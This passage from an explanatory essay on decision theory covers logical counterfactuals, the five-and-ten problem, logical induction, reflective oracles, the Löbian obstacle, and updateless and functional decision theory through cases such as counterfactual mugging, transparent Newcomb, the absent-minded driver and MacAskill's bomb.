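Vladimir Nesov suggested adding a step before the search. For each option, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take that option. If it finds such a proof, it takes the option immediately. Decision theorists call this playing chicken with the universe. If the proof system is sound, so that it proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because acting on it would make its conclusion false.

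This blocks the spurious argument. The universe program is simple, so the system can prove "if A = 10 then U = 10". If it could also prove "if A = 10 then U = 0", it could combine the two to prove that A is not 10. The agent would find that proof in its first check and output 10, making the proof's conclusion false, which is impossible if the system is sound. The system therefore cannot prove the spurious conditional, and the agent takes the $10. With limited time, the first check has to cover slightly longer proofs than the main search. Otherwise, the agent might find the spurious conditional but miss the slightly longer proof that A is not 10.

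The rule makes the agent rely on the soundness of its proof system, which the agent cannot prove. It also gives an odd meaning to the option the agent does not take. Because the axioms do not prove that the agent avoids the $5, they have a consistent interpretation in which it takes the $5. But in that interpretation, the agent may take the $5 only because a supposed proof that it would not do so has triggered the rule. This is harmless if only the choice of bill matters, but less clearly so if someone else's behaviour depends on why the agent chose as it did.

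A simpler agent looks for short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it finds. It takes the $10 in the problem above because the genuine proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they do not get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. A genuine proof of what happens if the agent takes the $10 has to work through the universe program, while a spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent does not take the $10. If we replace the universe with a provably equivalent but more complicated program, the shortest proof may therefore be spurious. Limiting proof length does not avoid Löb's theorem either, since Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length in 2016.

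### Taking each option now and then

An agent that is unsure of its own output does not have to divide by zero. A real machine can never be sure that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty does not always solve the problem, because an agent that is 95% confident of being in the five-and-ten problem can often repeat the spurious argument within that 95%. Imagining a hardware failure is also the wrong way to evaluate an action. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. If it always goes left for that reason, it is reasoning incorrectly.

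The agent could instead take each option with some small probability, at moments it cannot predict. Over many similar problems, this strategy, known as epsilon-exploration, gives the agent experience of every option, so it learns that $10 bills are worth more than $5 bills. However, the agent will also occasionally do something it has good reason to think is disastrous.

A deeper problem is that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from the same act done regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would not steal. The interviewer might not foresee a theft committed only as a rare random experiment, so the applicant could learn that stealing pays. But an applicant who then steals regularly will not get the job.

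A numerical example shows how much an agent can lose this way. Suppose an agent outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that number plus 100 times the probability a predictor assigned to the output being 5. The agent explores 1% of the time, and the predictor knows the agent's habits but cannot tell when it will explore.

| The agent's usual output | Probability the predictor gives to 5 | Payoff from outputting 5 | Payoff from outputting 10 |
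|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |

Whichever habit the agent has, it learns that outputting 10 gets it 5 more, so it settles on 10 and usually gets 11. With the other habit, it would usually have got 104. This is a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor cannot foresee the agent's experiments, so their results carry no information about its predictions, and even an agent that reasons evidentially learns the equivalent of taking both boxes.

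### Probabilities for logical claims

One can let the agent be uncertain about mathematics, including the output of its own program, instead of introducing randomness. Standard probability theory does not allow this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory requires the agent to be at least as confident of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the theory by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for it. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the usual requirement that nobody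 can exploit an agent's bets, which only a reasoner that knew every logical truth could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the weaker requirement. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, for example, the algorithm learns to give each about a 10% chance of being a 7.

A logical inductor can also have sensible beliefs about itself. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". At a price of 30 cents the sentence is true, so traders would buy it, and at 70 cents it is false, so they would sell. As n grows, the sentence's price on day n converges to 50 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The man in Damascus reached a similar balance when neither city looked better. A balance is guaranteed to exist only if traders respond continuously to prices, because no price would be stable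 if they could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price.

This solves the problem of belief but not the problem of choice. Suppose an agent uses the market to estimate its payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. Garrabrant described in 2017 how it could take the $5 every day. One trader starts with most of the wealth in the market and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The first bet was accurate, and the second is called off because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

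In this simple case, making the prices respect everything proved so far would be enough, because there is a short proof of what taking the $10 pays. That doesn't help when the agent has to learn what its options are worth from experience, since it never observes the results of options it doesn't take.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Agents that know each other's programs face another form of the problem. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player's program runs the other's to predict its choice, the programs call each other forever.

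*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The players ask it questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", and M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

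That last provision prevents a liar paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

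Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such questions. They also show that agents who use it to maximise expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, so in Matching Pennies each agent uses the oracle's randomness to choose heads half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate it ever more closely, although we never know when the answers are final. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles in games with several moves to let players reason consistently about each other's strategies.

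Reflective oracles make prediction consistent, but they do not supply logical counterfactuals. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent already has a program that gives the result of each of its possible actions. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would have a program that returned 10 for taking the ten and 5 for taking the five. In games, the program changes one player's action and holds the other players' programs fixed. Two identical agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma will both defect, since that is the only Nash equilibrium. Someone who thinks identical agents should cooperate will say that the assumed program computes the wrong counterfactuals. The agents also need unlimited computing power.

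### Learning which promises are reliable

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. The theory does not use counterfactuals, so it assigns no reward to the options the agent did not take.

One of their examples is a simplified version of the offer that extracted money from causal decision theorists. Option a pays 1/2 for certain. Option b pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a, and 0 if it chooses b. A deterministic agent that knows every logical truth, including what it will choose, cannot choose the option it believes to be best. If it will choose a, then b is worth 1 and is the better option. If it will choose b, then b is worth 0 and a is better.

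Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask for less. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
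- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis must do so badly that the running total of rewards minus promises falls without limit.

Suppose one hypothesis always recommends a and promises 1/2. Each test yields exactly 1/2, so the hypothesis's total stays at 0. By the coverage condition, its promise can exceed the agent's estimate only finitely many times, so from some round on the agent estimates at least 1/2. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. Option b yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose a in nearly every round. If a hypothesis promises 1 for b, its total falls by 1 in each test, and the agent can test it more and more rarely.

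The same reasoning solves a repeated five-and-ten problem in which taking the $5 bill gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 bill gives a reward of 1. The agent might initially be convinced that the $10 bill pays nothing, but it still has to test the hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for taking it. The prediction is correct, so the agent learns to take the $10 bill.

More generally, suppose that in each round t some option pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore learns to take one box. They prove a similar result for payoffs that are fixed by mathematics but look random to anyone with limited computing power. For example, an agent choosing between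 a payment of x and a remote binary digit of π learns to take the digit if x is below 1/2 and the payment if x is above 1/2.

They also show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses each round. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances that shrink over time but add up to an unlimited amount, so a run of bad luck never permanently excludes it. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses.

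When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each is guaranteed in the long run to get at least as much as it could secure with a fixed choice, whatever the other does. They can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

All these guarantees concern averages in the limit. They allow any choices in the first million rounds and do not constrain a decision that arises only once. The one-boxing result also requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests. If the tests were unpredictable, the agent could learn the wrong lesson, as the exploring agent did. Oesterheld and colleagues do not require their agents to randomise, partly because a standard reason for randomising is to minimise regret over options not taken, and minimising that regret can lead an agent to accept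 lower rewards.

### Why logical counterfactuals remain unsettled

Mathematicians often reason about impossible situations. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician could have replied that there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Since Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994, the answer on the strict logical view has been that everything would follow, including 1 = 2, but the first answer still seems better. A logical inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about such questions before it sees a proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this.

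Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by asking what happens in the most similar possible world where its if-clause is true. Mathematics is the same in every possible world, so a logical counterfactual would need an impossible world, and people disagree about which impossible worlds are most similar. If a program had output 10 instead of 5, an exact copy would presumably have output 10 too. It is less clear what would have happened with a differently written program that computes the same function, or one that only usually gives the same output. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over programs that resemble it less, but they know of no way to make this precise.

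An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin that runs the same decision algorithm should cooperate if supposing its own cooperation means supposing the twin's too. Otherwise, it should defect. Nobody can settle by observation whether the first supposition includes the second, because the algorithm has only one output and the alternative never happens. Functional decision theory relies on such counterfactuals, since it evaluates an option by supposing that the agent's decision function outputs it.

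A designer can solve the five-and-ten problem from the outside by treating the agent as a gap in the universe program, trying different programs in the gap, and seeing that those that output 10 earn more. But the program that ends up there has to reason about a universe in which the gap is already filled. Some theorists suggest that the agent should forget enough about itself to make both options possible again. That leaves the problem of deciding what it should forget. For example, if two twins run the same program and one forgets only its own output, the other's choice stays fixed, but if it forgets what their shared program does, both choices vary together.

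People take the larger bill without a theory of how to reason about their own decisions. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant note that this absurd prediction is harmless because it still makes the $5 look worse. The agent with the spurious proof makes an equally absurd prediction about the better option, so it doesn't take that option and never learns that the prediction was wrong.

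### Trusting a later self

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own future reasoning. Someone driving to a new city plans the route but leaves each turn of the wheel to their later self. An agent that acts only on proofs might want to justify similar trust in its later self, or in a more capable successor that it builds, by proving that whatever the successor proves is true. But if the two use the same proof system and the agent can prove this for every sentence, then by Löb's theorem it can prove every sentence, including false ones. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

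*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics assume that agents know the consequences of what they know, know that they know it, and know every theorem of the logic. Once the language contains self-referential sentences, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. The logic then becomes inconsistent if it also includes the ordinary principle that whatever an agent knows is true. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

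If the agent instead trusts its later selves without any proof, it may put a task off forever. Suppose it needs to press a button, but any day will do. Each day, it can leave the button alone because it trusts that it will press it later, and so it never does. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox.

Logical inductors achieve a limited kind of trust between these extremes. Very roughly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

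P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later assign a sentence φ a probability above 95%, it assigns φ a probability of at least about 95% now. Paradoxical sentences can be exceptions. Let φ be the sentence "on a certain later day, my probability for φ will be below 0.5". Given that its later probability will be 0.5 or more, the inductor assigns φ a probability close to 0, because φ would then be false. The exact theorem allows this because it replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" with a gradual one. The inductor's current expectations also come to match what it expects to expect later, much as the value of a plan for the urn was an average of its later values.

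But an agent can trust a successor's beliefs without trusting its choices. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant reported that the existing results on trusting choices covered only limited procedures, such as those that aim for a satisfactory outcome rather than the best one. A decision theory "tiles" if agents that use it would build successors that use it too. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, EDT does not tile, so an evidential agent that could rewrite itself might end up following a quite different policy. If it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it would choose that policy while it still knew almost nothing. Similarly, an updateless agent that keeps acting on its earliest beliefs about mathematics may follow a bad policy forever because of a mistake it has since corrected.

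## Can choosing a whole policy in advance remove the inconsistency?

An updateless agent that always acts on its earliest beliefs may repeat its earliest mistakes, but its choices always match its plans. A later choice can differ from a plan only if the agent ranks its options both before and after an observation, and an updateless agent ranks them only once.

To state this exactly, let a policy π assign an act π(o) to every observation o that the agent might make. The agent scores each policy with its prior, the probabilities it held before it made any of these observations:

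EU(π) = Σ P(w given π) × u(w), summing over possible worlds w.

It finds the policy π* with the highest score and, when it observes o, takes the action π*(o). "Given" is a placeholder like the one in Meacham's formula, and evidential and causal theorists fill it in differently.

The agent chooses the best plan, π*, and after observing o it does whatever π* assigns to o, so its plan and act agree by construction. If it repeated the calculation after observing o, it would get the same answer, because it would use the same prior, utilities and list of policies. This agreement doesn't depend on expected utility. The cautious agent with the second urn would bet on blue, as it planned, if it scored whole policies by their worst case and followed the best one. But an agent that always followed the worst policy would be just as consistent, so the case for updateless choice has to rest on how well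 the agents that use it do.

In many problems they do exactly as well as agents who conditionalise. Suppose the policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, and the payoff after an observation depends only on the act the agent performs there. Then

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o), summing over observations o,

and the best policy picks the best act for each observation, as conditionalising would. The cryptographer Wei Dai gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that first set out updateless decision theory (UDT). An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The best policy starts at 1/2, falls to 4/9 after one red ball and to 3/8 after two. The agent's answers depend on what it has seen, although its prior never changes.

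Updateless and conditionalising agents can choose differently when a payoff depends on what the agent would have done after another observation, when the policy affects what the agent will observe, or when the agent makes the same observation twice without knowing it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known case of the first sort in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, a perfectly honest being who reliably predicts people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

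| Policy if asked | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that conditionalises on tails gives heads a probability of 0, so the $10,000 adds nothing to its expected payoff and it refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays. Nesov rules out the easier reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and it learns of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand that penalised refusal.

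To show how the $10,000 stays in the calculation, Dai writes the game as a short program that runs once for each result of the toss. In the run where the coin lands in the agent's favour, the program calls a subroutine that predicts what the agent's code would output if Omega asked for the money. The agent looks for every place where its output makes a difference and finds that subroutine. It may ignore runs that its output does not affect, but it never sets their probabilities to zero.

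Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose that being an agent who pays raises the probability of receiving the $10,000 on heads by Δ. The policy of paying then gains 0.5 × $10,000 × Δ on average and costs 0.5 × $100, so it is better than refusing whenever Δ is more than 0.01.

The best policy depends on the agent's prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and its prior gives No-mega a probability of p. The policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Meeting Omega does not change this comparison, because the agent still uses its prior to evaluate the policies.

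Another commenter offered a more everyday comparison. A lottery company comes to someone's door with its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. The person is out, so a neighbour, Bob, buys one for them for $100, and it loses. Bob then asks for his $100 back. Someone else replied that the person owed Bob the money. But people want to stay on good terms with their neighbours and encourage such favours, whereas an agent who will never see Omega again has no such motive. Bob might also have handed over the winnings even to someone who would not have repaid him.

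### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the agent's policy affects what it is likely to see. The first box may hold $1,000,000, and the second always holds $1,000. If the predictor is never wrong, the four possible policies have these results.

| Policy | What the predictor can do | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever it sees | Fill the first box | $1,000,000 |
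| Take both boxes whatever it sees | Leave the first box empty | $1,000 |
| Take one box if the first is full, both if it is empty | Either, since each prediction would come true | $1,000 if she is stingy |
| Take both boxes if the first is full, one if it is empty | Neither, since each prediction would be false | None |

Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves the first box empty when she has a choice, and that anyone with the last policy is barred from playing. An updateless agent that treats its policy as evidence of the prediction adopts the first policy. It sees the million, takes it and leaves the $1,000. Agents who follow ordinary EDT or CDT take both boxes whatever they see, so they find the first box empty.

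The stranded driver's problem is similar. A driver whose policy is to pay the reward will probably get home, while one whose policy is to keep the money probably won't.

The result depends on the exact rule the predictor follows. In Meacham's version, the agent has to be willing to take an empty box and leave the $1,000. If the predictor instead considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the third policy also earns the million. If this predictor occasionally leaves the box empty by mistake, the third policy does better than the first, because it collects the $1,000 in those cases.

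An agent that ignores its observations may still take the $1,000. Suppose the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. On a causal reading of "given", no policy can now affect what is in the first box, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more whatever the prior. Meacham points out that a causal decision theorist would take both boxes here even if it could bind itself. An evidential decision theorist that could bind itself would commit to taking one box, unless its initial credences already specified what both boxes contained. The choice therefore depends on what the agent supposes when it considers a policy and on which facts its prior leaves open.

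### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced a problem in which the agent makes the same observation twice. A driver going home from a bar reaches an intersection and, if he continues, a second one that looks the same. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

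If the driver cannot randomise, his best plan is to continue, which earns 1, because always exiting means exiting at the first intersection and getting 0. But suppose he plans to continue and then reaches an intersection that he thinks is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is now worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan, even though he has learned only what he expected to learn and his tastes are the same. If he then infers that he would also have exited at an earlier intersection, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

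Randomising gives him a better plan. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he passes both with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p), so

EU(p) = 1 × p² + 4 × p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Yet he still finds a reason to change his plan. With p = 2/3, he reaches the second intersection on two journeys out of three, so out of every five intersections he comes to, three are first ones. He is therefore 0.6 confident that he is at the first. Suppose he can now choose a new probability p for this intersection and any later one. From the first intersection, the rest of the journey is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The new probability is worth

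0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

Keeping to 2/3 scores 1.6, and switching to 1/3 scores 1.8. But if the driver switches at the first intersection he reaches, he earns only 1 on average. The 1.8 depends on a 40% chance that he has already passed an intersection under the old plan, but he would have reasoned the same way at that intersection and switched there.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the start and at the intersection differ but do not conflict. In their view, the driver can decide only what to do at the intersection where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he is at the first intersection and continues, he will continue again with probability 2/3, so continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing now with probability p is then worth

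0.6 × 2p + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6,

whatever p is. He has nothing to gain by departing from his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept this as a plausible way to understand the problem but deny that it is the only one. They ask why the driver should believe that a change now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. Other replies to their first paper also recommend exiting with probability 1/3, for different reasons. Itzhak Gilboa, for example, treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may act first. In another equilibrium of that game, one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2. A real driver cannot achieve this because he behaves the same way at both intersections.

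Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an approach in which the driver controls his present and future choices but not his past ones. The only stable rule is then to exit with probability 5/9. A driver who follows it earns about 1.19 on average, less than the 4/3 from the best plan.

An updateless driver does not need to estimate where he is. At each intersection, he works out that 4p − 3p² is highest at 2/3 and continues with that probability. If he cannot randomise, he always continues and earns 1, whereas Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach has no stable answer, because a driver who expects to continue wants to exit and vice versa. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 post with the same title as their paper, Dai wonders why they did not tell the driver to remember or recompute the best plan. One of Dai's guesses is that the probability of being at the first intersection intuitively ought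 to play some role. A commenter on the post found UDT unsatisfying as an account of belief because it does not use that probability.

### Which beliefs lead back to the best plan?

Someone who rejects updateless choice may still want an agent's choices within a problem to match the plan that was best at the start. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that whether they match depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to where it is and on what it thinks its present choice implies about its choices in places that look the same. It describes two combinations of these views under which the best plan is always stable, drawing on earlier work that includes a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

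The driver can work out the probability that he is at each intersection in two ways. He can count intersections, as he did when he arrived at 0.6. Or he can reason that he always knew he would reach an intersection, so arriving at one gives him no reason to change the probabilities of the three possible journeys. If a journey includes both intersections, he then divides its probability equally between them. With either method, he can treat his choice as affecting only this intersection, as causal decision theorists do, or as settling what he does at both, as evidential decision theorists do.

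| How he assigns probabilities | Stable chance of continuing if his choice affects only this intersection | Best chance of continuing if his choice settles both |
|---|---|---|
| Counts intersections | 2/3 (earns 1.33) | 0.53 (earns 1.28) |
| Keeps the probabilities of the journeys | 0.74 (earns 1.32) | 2/3 (earns 1.33) |

Another commenter on Dai's post explains that the evidential driver goes wrong by counting a journey twice if it passes through both intersections. The driver makes two decisions on such a journey but receives only one payoff. The causal driver is right to count it twice because he evaluates one intersection at a time.

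An agent whose reasoning is consistent with the best plan may still follow a worse one. Suppose someone offers the driver 1.5 to stop at any intersection he reaches. The best policy is to accept, since the drive is worth only 4/3. But a causal driver who counts intersections and expects to refuse values the rest of his journey at 1.6, so he refuses. If he expected to accept, he would know he was at the first intersection, and he would accept. Either expectation leads him to act as he expected, and once at an intersection he has no reason to prefer the better policy. Aumann, Hart and Perry say that he can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. An updateless driver compares the two policies wherever he is and accepts.

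Comparing every policy can be much harder than this. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* identifies a strong obstacle to finding or even approximating the best plan in such problems. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that a set of choices that is stable by the causal standard always exists. An agent with limited computing power may have to settle for a stable set of choices, even if a better policy is available.

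Similar reasoning might let a causal theorist take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor may be simulating the agent, and if the agent might be in that simulation, taking one box could cause the predictor to fill the real box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study generalisations of this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

In counterfactual mugging, this approach can match the best plan. Suppose that Omega simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads, and that the agent cannot tell the simulation from reality. When Omega asks for $100, the agent then has an even chance of being in the simulation, where paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. Paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, exactly what the policy was worth before the toss, even though the agent has taken all its evidence into account. But this reasoning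 works only if Omega predicts by simulation and the agent, if simulated, would care what happens to the real one. If Omega instead predicts the agent by studying its past behaviour, the agent can be sure that it is real, and a causal theorist will refuse to pay.

### How the updateless theories differ

In Dai's theory, the agent is a program, S, with access to its own code. S receives its memories and sensory data as an input, X, and returns an output, Y. It has preferences about how certain other programs run, including programs that represent the physical universe. For each possible Y, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. The estimate covers every program that uses S and every program whose behaviour is logically tied to that of S, such as a differently written program that always gives the same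 output. Dai leaves the estimate to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", because it requires logical counterfactuals, which nobody knows how to define.

The 2009 version chooses only the output for the input it has received, not a whole policy, so an agent can fail to coordinate its choices across different inputs. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently after the other result. The agent sees heads and believes there is an 80% chance that it would take $10 on tails. The expected value of taking $10 is 0.8 × $10 = $8, and that of taking $20 is 0.2 × $20 = $4, so it takes $10. With similar beliefs, it does the same on tails. In February 2010, Dai corrected the theory so that the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which leads it to take $20 after either result.

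Meacham's cohesive decision theory also chooses a complete mapping but does not treat the agent as a program. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem, which as before consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts. The agent follows the strategy with the highest value of

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w), summing over possible worlds w,

where ic and iu are its initial credences and utilities and the colon is the familiar placeholder. The evidential version takes one box when both are transparent. In a second formula, Meacham uses the agent's current utilities, and replaces its initial credences with an average of what it now thinks they might have been.

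The agent's evidence still affects what it does, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different credences. But its current credences affect the ranking of strategies only through that average. Meacham finds it arbitrary to rank strategies by the first credences the agent happened to have. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence. An agent that uses them sets aside everything it has learned when it ranks strategies, not just the result of one coin toss. Meacham also sketches a global version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent, so that different people coordinate as one person's choices do over time.

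Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. According to Schwarz's critical blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, they were motivated by the view that whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent, and that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem fare better even when both boxes are transparent. FDT evaluates an option by supposing that the agent's decision function outputs it and letting everything that depends on that function change accordingly, including an accurate prediction of the agent's choice.

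In the transparent version, this works only if the agent doesn't first condition on seeing the million. If it did, supposing that the function returned "take both" would leave the million in the box and add $1,000. So FDT has to treat what the agent sees as an input to the function, not as a fixed fact about the world. FDT disagrees with a causal version of cohesive decision theory when the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. The causal version holds the prediction fixed while it varies the strategy, but FDT varies both because the prediction depends on the same function.

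| Theory | What the agent varies | How it treats observations |
|---|---|---|
| UDT, 2009 version | Its program's output on the present input | They select which output to vary but do not change the prior |
| UDT, 2010 version | The whole mapping from inputs to outputs | They select an entry in the best mapping |
| Cohesive decision theory | A strategy for every decision problem | They affect the act through current credences, but initial credences rank the strategies |
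| FDT | The output of its decision function | They are inputs to the function |

### Acting on a plan nobody made

A resolute agent and an updateless agent can both give up $100 that they would keep if they decided afresh. The resolute agent does so because it adopted a plan, whereas the updateless agent may never have made one. Meacham notes that cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. Like standard theories, it prescribes acts to an agent in a decision problem. The absent-minded driver can therefore work out the best policy for the first time at an intersection and follow it.

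In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so it has no earlier resolution to pay that it could keep. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that was best according to its prior, even though it never considered the question while it held that prior.

Even if the agent had heard of the game before the toss and planned to pay, it would not meet the conditions McClennen and Gauthier set for keeping to a plan. McClennen requires the agent's earlier and later preferences to both favour the plan, but after tails it prefers to keep the $100. Under Gauthier's test, it could also abandon the plan because, unlike the rescued driver, it would have lost nothing if it had never agreed to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, for the sake of a benefit it knows it will not receive.

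## Is updateless choice itself coherent?

Someone who pays Omega after tails loses only $100. In other cases, the policy that is best according to an agent's prior requires the agent to accept ruin or death, and critics doubt that a theory that implies this can describe rational choice.

### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

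CDT and EDT recommend paying for Right. FDT recommends Left, and so does updateless choice if the predictor simulated what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars.

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once the bomb is there |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | D/10²⁴ | D |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

Judged in advance, taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. Once the agent sees the bomb, though, it is choosing between paying the $100 and dying in agony.

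MacAskill argues that this violates a basic constraint, Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent that knows the state of the world and what each act would yield should take the act that yields the most. He expects the objection that nobody is ever completely certain, and answers that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

Guaranteed Payoffs is a narrow form of decision-tree separability, because it makes the parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach irrelevant to the choice. It also implies that the rescued driver is wrong to pay the reward and that it is wrong to drink the toxin. Anyone who thinks the driver should pay therefore already rejects Guaranteed Payoffs, but MacAskill's case makes that rejection look much harder to defend.

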